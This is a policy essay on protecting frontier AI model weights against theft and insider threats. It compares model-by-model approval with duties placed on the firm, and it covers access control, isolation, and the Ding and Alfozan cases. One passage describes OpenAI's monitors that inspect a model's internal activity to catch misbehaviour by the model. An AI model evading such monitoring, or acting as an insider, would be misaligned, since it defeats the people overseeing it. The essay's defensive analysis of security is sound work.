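# Model-Weight Security and Insider Risk: Why They Are Duties of the Firm and How Model-by-Model Rules Try to Impose Them

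## What are model weights, and what does a model approval decide?

Model-weight security is the protection of trained AI models against theft. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A few companies build the most capable models, usually called frontier models. Each company holds the models it has on sale, older versions, and newer ones still in testing. Lawmakers who want to protect these models can make decisions about one model at a time or put duties on the company.

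To see why the choice matters, suppose a company asks a regulator to approve a new model for release. The regulator reads the test results, checks how the company stores the new model's weights, and approves it. A month later, a systems administrator whose account reaches every model in the company steals a copy of the weights of a stronger model, which the company is still testing and has shown to nobody outside. Everything the company told the regulator was true, and it has broken no term of its approval, because the approval covered only the new model.

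### Weights, and what a thief can do with them

A language model is, for most practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions, and produces a score for each piece of text that might come next. Training adjusts the weights until those scores are good, which is slow and expensive. In a report on protecting weights, the research organization RAND (2024) wrote that the largest models need terabytes of storage. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

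A thief pays none of that. According to RAND, the thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the plan for how the numbers fit together), which an expert might be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimates that running the model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), or less than seven dollars for a million words.

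Most of the developer's safeguards are outside the weights file. Customers normally use a frontier model through the company's servers, where the company can check who is asking, block some requests, log the rest and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these controls. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the weights retain that training, but someone who has them can train the model further until the refusals weaken or disappear. RAND therefore judges that for an attacker with the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible."

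The company also cannot take the copy back. A bank can cancel a stolen card because the card works only while the bank's system accepts it, but weights work on any suitable computer. The original never goes missing, so the company may not notice the theft, and an arrest recovers only the copies that the police find. RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps a second, as already leaked beyond recall. Its report cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The loss shrinks somewhat over time, because a stolen model's commercial value drops as it falls behind newer ones. But if the model could help someone build a weapon on the day of the theft, it probably still can years later.

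Weight security applies only to models whose weights are secret. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, guarding particular copies has no value, as RAND notes. The decision to publish is separate and comes earlier. A company that publishes one model and keeps another closed still has to guard the closed one.

### Access control and insiders

Access control determines which people and programs may do what with which files and machines. For weights, it matters greatly whether someone can only use a model or can also read its file. Hundreds of employees may need to query a model, but few need to be able to copy it. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them, so a company can give its staff an interface that returns answers and resists copying. Somebody still has to maintain the underlying machines, which is one way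 an administrator can end up with an account that reaches everything. The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than an engineer leaving with a memorized architecture.

An insider is someone with authorized access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it, acts under coercion or is careless. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a wider definition, in which an insider is anyone who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. It uses "insider threat" for the possibility that such a person does harm. Both definitions cover well-meaning people. CISA's examples include employees who open an infected attachment or let someone follow them through a secure entrance, as well as people who steal trade secrets or are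 recruited by outside criminals. So the administrator in the opening case need not be a spy. The weights would be just as far out of reach if an outsider had tricked the administrator out of a password and used the account.

An insider threat program is an organization's standing arrangements to vet, train and monitor the people it trusts, and to respond when something looks wrong. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2022) says that successful programs "limit or monitor access across organizational functions." Because these programs span the organization, they are awkward to describe as a feature of any one model. A background check, for example, covers a person regardless of which models that person later works on.

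### What a model approval decides

A model approval is a regulator's decision on whether one named model may be trained, released or exported. The developer submits a file about the model. There is no settled list of what goes in it, but Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of workshops that two research centers held in 2023, sketched what a developer might report to a government registry of large models:

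- the computing power that training required
- key facts about the training data and the architecture
- performance, including results of tests for dangerous capabilities
- the risk management and security practices in place

The last item is partly a fact about the company, sitting in a file about a model.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues that raised licensing as a possibility, recommended that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities or is hard to control, and that outsiders scrutinize the findings before they inform any decision to deploy. It listed high cybersecurity standards separately from this risk assessment, among "other requirements."

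A model approval can be yes, no, or yes within limits, and the United States has recently made all three kinds of decision without a licensing statute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime. Each decision applied to particular models and determined who could use them and when. Outsiders cannot tell how much officials also ask about the company's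 security, because the White House has not released the testing framework it finalized in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A formal proposal for model approval, the MONITOR Act, is now before Congress. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same week, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. This difference matters for theft because a model is worth stealing from the day its training ends, and its release may come months later or never.

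Approvals can carry conditions, which are requirements the developer must meet to get an approval or keep it in force. Some are met once, such as completing a certain test before launch, while others are ongoing. A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have made licensing requirements "conditioned on developers maintaining" programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework refers both to companies seeking licenses and to information about models, so it falls somewhere between company licensing and model approval, but a model approval could use the same kind of condition equally well. Such a condition requires the company to keep a program going, and the program can cover much more than one model.

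If the license belongs to a model, the regulator's obvious penalty is to withdraw it. In the opening case, withdrawal would take the approved model off the market but would not recover the stolen one. The fear of losing a product's revenue might still have made the company more careful with its administrators before the theft, and this deterrent is a large part of the case for approval conditions.

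### What a duty on the developer asks

A developer-level duty applies to a company because of what it is or does, regardless of which models it has. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the case for basing frontier AI law on such duties. They separate the trigger, which brings a company under the law, from the substance, which is what the company must then do. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The substance can include practices that no test of a model would reveal, such as how the company screens new hires or guards its unpublished algorithms.

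Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a law could also use a model as the trigger but regulate the whole firm. Any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 arithmetic operations would then have duties across all its risky activities. They think this design shares some weaknesses of model-based triggers, such as relying on computing power, which is a poor guide to danger, but they call it "well worth considering."

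The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, came close to this design in its July 2026 version. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must produce transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, includes unauthorized access to weights and their exfiltration among the incidents to be reported. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lists "storage" with development, use and deployment as activities through which a developer can create catastrophic risk, so it covers models that nobody is using or selling.

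Other drafts include a test of the company's revenue. The federal draft known as the Great American AI Act counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue is above $50 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws, by contrast, apply a revenue test only to a narrower class of "large" frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys them.

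The end of such a duty gets less attention than its start. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition, a company whose spending falls below the threshold, and which plans no larger spending, is no longer covered, even though it still has all its old weights. If the trigger is instead whether the company "has trained" a large model, the company stays covered unless the statute provides otherwise. The "has trained" wording seems better suited to preventing theft, because the weights remain worth stealing after the spending stops.

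Governments are trying to combine both kinds of rule. Senate negotiators want a single bill to impose a duty of care on AI firms and create a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Voluntary commitments can also apply to companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

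### Three readings of "cannot express"

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that directives on how a developer handles its models will miss failures such as poor vetting of employees. A stronger version of this claim is that a model approval cannot express firm-wide security duties. But "cannot express" is ambiguous, and evidence for one reading may not support another.

Read most literally, the claim is that no term in the approval of one model could oblige the company to vet all its administrators. This is a question about drafting and legal powers, and one workable example would refute the claim. The Blumenthal wording already makes it look doubtful, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers describe their security in a document about a model.

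A second reading is that the condition, however it is worded, applies at the wrong time or to the wrong models. Weights exist before anyone applies for approval. Some models never come up for approval, because the company uses them only in-house or abandons them. What counts as a new model is also open to dispute, since developers constantly retrain and combine existing ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a statute can define it in advance. In the opening case, the stolen model had no approval to which a condition could attach. A regulator could instead attach a company-wide condition to the approved model, but it would bind the company only while that approval was in force.

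The last reading concerns checking and enforcement. Officials can test a model by asking it questions, but to learn whether a company closes departing employees' accounts on the day they leave, they have to inspect the company repeatedly against a standard such as RAND's five security levels. Even testing models strains the agencies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline, so the institute concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity." But a duty on the developer also needs inspectors, so weak enforcement counts against model approval only if a law aimed at the company would be better enforced.

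## Why can a firm not secure its models one at a time?

The administrator in the opening case could steal a model that no regulator had seen because one account had access to every model in the company. A company can limit which models each account can access, and it can isolate its best model in other ways too. How well this works varies by security measure, and depends largely on whether the company can strengthen the measure for one model without changing it for the rest.

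A measure that passes this test is a model-specific control, and one that fails is a firm-wide control. Some measures fail because the improvement also protects other models, as with background checks. Others fail because the improvement achieves little until the company makes it everywhere, since an attacker who finds one server patched can look for an unpatched one.

### Sorting the measures

Encryption is the easiest protection to apply to one model at a time. A company can encrypt each model's weights with a different key, so that nobody can read them without that key. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an OpenAI proposal to keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip that runs them, and to let only authorized chips decrypt them. With separate keys, a company could replace one model's key, or limit it to fewer chips, without affecting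 any other model. Similarly, it could give one model a dedicated cluster (a group of machines that runs only that model) or let only a short list of people open that model's weights file.

Developers do use such controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule that employees who need access to weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar rule for the storage accounts that held OpenAI's weights. An internal service called AccessManager let OpenAI set stricter or looser rules for each resource.

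Even controls meant for a single model, such as a short access list, partly depend on systems the whole firm shares. OpenAI's research staff requested access through one service, AccessManager, which relied on a single Microsoft login system, Azure Entra ID. In such a setup, the access list is stored in a shared system, and anyone who can edit that system can add people to the list.

The login system fails the test. An engineer who works on three models normally has one account and one laptop, so stricter sign-in rules or limits on which programs the laptop may run protect all three. Intrusion monitoring fails because an attacker can start far from the weights, so the company has to watch the whole route. Patching fails for the reason already given. Data-center entry controls fail where machines for several models share a hall and guards, although a locked cage around one model's racks would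 pass.

Anthropic planned its defenses around six kinds of attack:

1. compromise of employees' devices
2. tampering with software or other supplies
3. break-ins at offices and coercion of staff
4. attacks on its cloud services
5. expansion of limited access into wider access
6. removal of the data

The first four threats are ways of getting in, and none of them depends on which model the thief wants. To meet these threats, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls and activated the new standard for the launch of one model, Claude Opus 4. It kept the option of turning measures off if the model proved not to need them. It could easily relax the two-person rule for one set of weights, but it seems unlikely to let unapproved programs back onto staff laptops. While that restriction lasts, it protects the older models too.

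The US government already has names for these categories in computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog from the US standards agency, calls a control "common" if it protects several systems but is run by someone other than the people in charge of them, inside or outside the organization. A "system-specific" control is mainly the responsibility of the people in charge of one system, and a "hybrid" control combines the two. Candidates for common controls include physical security, personnel security, incident response, login controls and boundary protection. This list closely matches the failures above. Sharing controls saves money because the organization builds and checks each one once, but it also creates the risk of what NIST calls "a single point of failure."

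NIST cautions that a control's wording does not show whether it is common or system-specific, because that depends on how the organization has set it up. The same caution applies to the test used here, so its result holds only for one company at one time and can change if the company rebuilds its systems.

### Mixed cases

Training code is only partly specific to any one model, because developers reuse much of it for the next. A company can restrict the newest model's settings and data to a few people, but it also uses the underlying code to train other models. Someone who plants a flaw in that code could affect every model the company trains afterwards.

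Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, raise a similar problem. If one storage service holds the checkpoints of several models, they all depend on its administrators and backups, even if each training run has its own folder and key. An old checkpoint may also be the starting point for a new model, so a thief who takes it gets part of the successor as well.

Sometimes it is unclear how many models a firm has to protect. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations of a new large language model." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has guardrails that block certain requests and that Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those guardrails. A regulator working from product names could approve the two separately, with different security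 conditions. If they run on the same weights, as these descriptions suggest, the weaker condition would determine the protection for both.

Limits on outgoing data are mixed in another way. Anthropic has begun to cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and it hopes eventually to make the cap so low that a thief would find it very difficult to take a whole model unnoticed. The company can set this cap for one cluster, so the measure passes the test, but its strength depends on the model's size. Suppose the cap is one megabyte per second (an invented figure). A two-terabyte model would then take about 23 days to leak, and one a tenth as large would take a little over two days. The company cannot simply lower the cap for the smaller model, because the cap must leave room for the model's ordinary answers.

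Monitoring, too, can apply only to chosen models rather than the whole firm. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But this monitoring mainly catches misbehavior by the model, and would not detect a stranger using an administrator's stolen password to copy the weights file.

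An incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows how one weakness can expose several models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work. This access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took weights, so the incident is evidence about unauthorized use and only suggestive about theft. But a rule that covered only Mythos Preview would have had to address a flaw in a supplier platform that also served other models.

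### Shared risk in numbers

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of them is an estimate for a real company. Suppose a thief can reach model *i* by either of two independent routes in a given year. The shared systems fail with probability *s*, and such a failure exposes every model. The model's own defenses fail with probability *m*. The thief gets nothing only if both routes hold, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*). The chance of theft is therefore

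1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*).

With *s* = 5% and *m* = 1%, this is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%. The company can now put its effort into one model's defenses or into the shared systems.

| Change | Risk to the chosen model | Risk to each other model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| Halve *m* for the chosen model | 5.475% | 5.95% |
| Halve *s* | 3.475% | 3.475% |

For a single model, cutting *s* by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.99 points, about as much as the 0.95 points from cutting *m* by the same amount. Halving *s* does more here only because *s* is larger. If the two values were swapped, halving *m* would be the better choice for that model. This part of the result therefore assumes that most of the danger comes through shared systems, which Anthropic's list of attacks makes plausible but does not prove.

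The last column does not depend on that assumption. Cutting *s* lowers the risk for every model, while cutting *m* for one model lowers only that model's risk. A company with ten such models can expect 0.595 thefts. Halving *s* lowers that number to 0.3475. Halving *m* for all ten models, which could take ten separate projects, lowers it only to 0.5475.

Shared systems also make a firm more likely to lose many models at once. With these numbers, the chance of losing all ten models in one year is slightly above 5%, because a single shared failure is enough. If each model had the same 5.95% risk but the models shared no dependencies, the chance of losing all ten would be less than one in a trillion. But the chance of losing at least one would rise from 14% to about 46%, because thieves would have ten separate systems to attack. Separation is therefore attractive mainly when each new system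 is much better than the shared one it replaces.

The formula also treats the two routes as alternatives, but real defenses are often layered. A thief with an administrator's password may still need a second employee's approval to open the weights. Suppose this requirement stops four out of five shared failures from reaching one model. For that model, *s* falls from 5% to 1% and total risk falls to 1.99%, which is lower than it would be after halving *s* for the whole company. The other models stay at 5.95%.

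### Isolation

A company could go much further than one good lock and give its most dangerous model its own machines, network and staff, which would turn many firm-wide controls into model-specific ones. This is the best argument for securing models separately, and security engineers have worked it out in some detail.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top of RAND's five-step scale, where the attackers are the most capable states. A company would run its sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside. Inside that network it would build "Weight Enclaves," still more isolated areas for the models it designates as needing this protection. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed could run there, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Lower-risk models would stay outside the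 enclaves.

A company can, to some extent, protect one model better than another. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can already use proven technology to build isolated facilities for running trained models. OpenAI has moved partway toward this by requiring its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra and its cyber models, and by putting stronger barriers between risky workloads and the internet.

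These protections slow research. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each enclave would have to fit in a single facility, with no direct network link to another enclave, and large transfers would travel on encrypted drives. The draft concedes that training spread over several sites "may prove infeasible" under these conditions. RAND lists fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access among the constraints of its own design. Fixed software is much less of a problem for a finished model than for one whose developers are still changing it, but thieves may want the unfinished model most.

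OpenAI reports that its stricter research environments came with "great cost and delays to frontier research." It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened these environments and extended its monitoring. On August 18, 2026, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new setup. OpenAI had concluded only on August 7 that Astra might be that capable, and by then it already had Astra work to migrate. A company that waits for a model's test results before isolating it has already kept the weights somewhere less secure.

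Anthropic's view of isolated networks shifted during 2026. In May, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it skeptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had not concentrated on physical security to match. Its progress suggests that isolation for running models will arrive well before isolation for the research that produces them.

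Even a company that pays this price still shares some security measures across models. The enclaves in the draft separate a group of sensitive models from the rest, but the draft does not require an enclave for each model. OpenAI's strictest safeguards also cover a class of work, including cyber-related work on models other than Astra. This is sensible, since separate buildings and staff for every model would be very expensive. But models of the same rank still share a login system and a set of guards, and a failure in either can expose all of them.

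A firm's models still share senior administrators, who have to decide which models go into an enclave, approve the people who work there and settle disputes about access. The draft makes the chief security officer or a site manager responsible for certifying the secure facilities. A company can reduce any one person's power by requiring two people for important actions, as the draft does, but at some level the same few executives oversee everything. Staff vetting also covers the whole firm. The draft assigns a sensitivity level to every position in the organization, and OpenAI, in a statement on security for its partnerships with countries, promises continuous oversight of all personnel with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models.

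Models also share suppliers, and using more suppliers can help or hurt security. The draft calls for data exchanged between two secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so that a thief has to defeat both. Keeping copies of a model on several suppliers' machines makes theft easier, because the thief has to defeat only the weakest. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic trains and runs its models with three large cloud providers and on several kinds of chip, each with a different security design. Even an isolated model would need chips, and a flaw in a widely used chip could affect both an enclave and the ordinary clusters.

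What people know is the hardest thing to isolate. RAND noted in its 2024 report that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need to read its weights, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run efficiently. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, observed that a valuable training method may be only a couple of lines of code, and warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government secrecy would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. OpenAI has tried a milder version that it calls "information tenting," which limits which employees can see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces, according to a Financial Times report summarized by McKay in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. When an engineer changes projects, the company can revoke access to the first project's files the same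 day, but the engineer will still remember how that model works.

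## What does protection against insiders require of an employer?

The fullest public record of an insider theft at an AI company concerns documents about chips and software, not model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese startup and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

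A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

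The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding in court, but it is not reassuring about security, because the copying went on for about eleven months.

### Know-how, code and weights

The newest case also concerns information outside the weights file. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press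 that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026).

By late November, prosecutors had also alleged that Alfozan had ties to the Saudi government, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). No court has tested these allegations. A judge ordered him held without bail in October, but he was out on bond by November 25, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

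A third dispute involves hardware and a domestic competitor, Apple. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files on an unreleased device to personal accounts, pitched the device to Apple, and then returned to work there (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

These cases pose less immediate danger of misuse than a theft of weights would, because someone with Google's chip documents still has to build the chips, gather data and train a model. But know-how is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 ways to steal it and concludes that computer security alone is not enough, since a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. Source code is easier to guard than know-how, because a company can restrict and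 log access to the files, but harder to guard than weights, because the files are small and many engineers need them.

No employee of a frontier developer is publicly known to have stolen the weights of its best model. The two leaks that RAND counted came through people outside the developers' staff. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers before a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These people count as insiders if the term covers anyone with authorized access, but a program limited to the developer's own employees would have missed them.

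Outsiders have also used a restricted model through a contractor without taking its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment.

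### The program, step by step

An insider threat program begins before a person is hired and continues after they leave. The EU's code of practice includes several of its steps, and federal rules already require cleared defense contractors and nuclear plants to run similar programs. The most detailed public proposal on vetting for AI companies is Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which adapts practices from firms that handle export-controlled technology.

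To decide which posts are sensitive, the company lists them and grades each by the harm its holder could do. Just Security suggests light screening for most staff, a deeper review for people who query unreleased models or test whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, and the strictest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This is sensible for weights but works less well for know-how, because formal permissions understate what a person can learn. Alfozan, for example, had no authority to enter the conference room, according to the complaint.

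**Background checks.** For the top posts, the article would use the government's security-clearance guidelines, which weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A check made at hiring soon goes out of date. Prosecutors said Ding began stealing three years after he joined Google, when a Chinese company was courting him, so even a perfect check in 2019 would not have found this. The article recommends continuous vetting for the most sensitive roles. OpenAI was already strengthening its staff vetting in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. If the allegations against Alfozan prove true, it will still be unclear whether a check failed or there was nothing to find in July 2025.

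**Least access** means that each person gets only the access the job needs, and loses it when the job changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a version of this, compartmentalization, as the central principle for protecting know-how. Under it, few people should hold a complete secret, so that one disloyal employee can give away only part of it. Least access now has to cover software too, because companies give AI agents accounts much like those of staff, and security teams have begun to count the agents as possible insiders. Rep. Ted Lieu's office noted recent security incidents involving AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

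**Two-person approval** requires a second employee to agree before anyone opens or moves the weights, as under Anthropic's rule. It suits rare, definite acts such as copying a weights file. It is useless against an insider who reads or remembers documents, because no company could ask for a second signature every time an engineer opens one. It also weakens if colleagues approve each other's requests out of habit, so the share of requests they refuse or question is worth knowing.

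**Logging and review.** Companies in other industries log who opens which stored file. Just Security argues that AI companies should also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce sensitive information that no file contains. Reviewing these records is harder than collecting them. The complaint against Alfozan cites camera footage of him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, and his repeated questions to a workplace tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and they seem to have become evidence only after somebody found the recorder.

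Staff need training to recognize a suspicious request, a forged email or a colleague in trouble, and to know whom to tell. Contractors need the same training, given how people reached Mythos. Most companies can state how many employees finished a course, but that number is weak evidence of whether employees would report a friend.

**Response.** Somebody has to investigate, preserve evidence and decide when to cut off the suspect's access. The timing was difficult in OpenAI's case. After finding the recorder, the company added a camera to the room, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. On October 5, staff allegedly found a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him on October 9, the day of his arrest. Waiting produced better evidence, and an earlier dismissal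 might have prompted him to leave the country. But the company may have had a suspect on its staff for part of those nine days, and the public does not know what he could still access.

On an employee's last day, the company removes access by closing accounts and collecting badges and laptops. That would not have stopped Ding, whose documents had left Google's network at least eight months before he resigned. The allegation about the device files also involves personal accounts. A company therefore also has to review a departing employee's recent file transfers.

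### What a test of the model could show

Most of these steps leave no trace in a model's behavior, so an inspector would have to look at the employer.

| Step | How an inspector could check it | What querying the model could show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive posts | Compare the list with who can really reach the weights | Nothing |
| Background checks | Sample the personnel files | Nothing |
| Least access | Compare permissions with job duties | Whether one test account can use one model |
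| Two-person approval | Try to open the weights alone | Nothing |
| Logging and review | Plant suspicious activity and wait | Whether reviewers notice a planted query |
| Training and reporting | Send fake phishing emails; interview staff | Nothing |
| Response | Run an exercise; read past case files | Very little, unless a planted query sets off an alarm |
| Removal of access | Compare departures with live accounts | Whether one former employee's login still works |

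The partial exceptions test accounts and reviewers, and only use a model as the target. They are better at exposing a failure than at proving success. An inspector who finds that a former engineer's login still works has found a problem, but one who finds it disabled has learned only about one account on one day. Querying a model also goes through the interface for using it, while an administrator who copies weights goes through the storage system, which may have entirely different logs.

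### How well do these programs work?

The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from insiders who were detected. CERT, a security research center at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected insider cases for more than two decades. In a 2005 report, *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 incidents. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorized access when they attacked. Most had also behaved in ways that worried people at work before the attack.

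The first finding supports removing access promptly, since many of these people should no longer have been able to get in. The second is weaker than it seems, because a study of known saboteurs does not count the loyal employees who worried their colleagues in the same way. A company therefore cannot use it to estimate how often such a warning sign is right. Sabotage also differs from espionage, in that a saboteur often acts from a grievance and leaves visible damage, while a spy has good reason to stay on pleasant terms with colleagues.

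RAND's 2024 recommendations for protecting weights rest heavily on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them insider threat specialists. Interviews are a reasonable way to draw up a list of measures, but they do not show how many thefts each measure would prevent. A controlled comparison would need many similar companies and many detected thefts, and the AI industry has few of either.

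False alarms are easier to reason about. Let *b* be the share of staff who are stealing, *d* the chance that monitoring flags a thief, and *f* the chance that it flags an honest employee. The chance that a flagged person is a thief is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, one of them a thief, suppose that a year of monitoring has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each honest employee. It would flag about 50 honest people, and the chance that a flagged employee is the thief would be under 2%. These figures are optimistic. A system that wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each working day would produce about 1,250 false alarms a year.

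Narrowing the group makes alarms much more reliable. If the company applies the same monitoring only to the 50 people who could copy weights, and the thief is one of them, it should expect about one false alarm every two years, and a flagged person is the thief about 65% of the time. Grading the posts, the first step of the program, therefore makes the later steps more effective and spares thousands of people from close surveillance. This assumes that the thief is among the 50, which is plausible for weights but much less so for know-how.

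OpenAI's investigation avoided this problem because staff had first found a recorder in a particular room. They could then ask who had been near that room during a few days, instead of which of several thousand employees seemed disloyal. Regular searches of sensitive rooms may be a better use of resources than another system for scoring behavior, though one case is not enough to establish that.

### Privacy, employment law and nationality

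The strictest vetting examines an employee's finances, travel, family and friends, and continuous vetting keeps doing so for years. This seems defensible for someone who can copy a model that might help build a weapon, but not for a recruiter or a designer.

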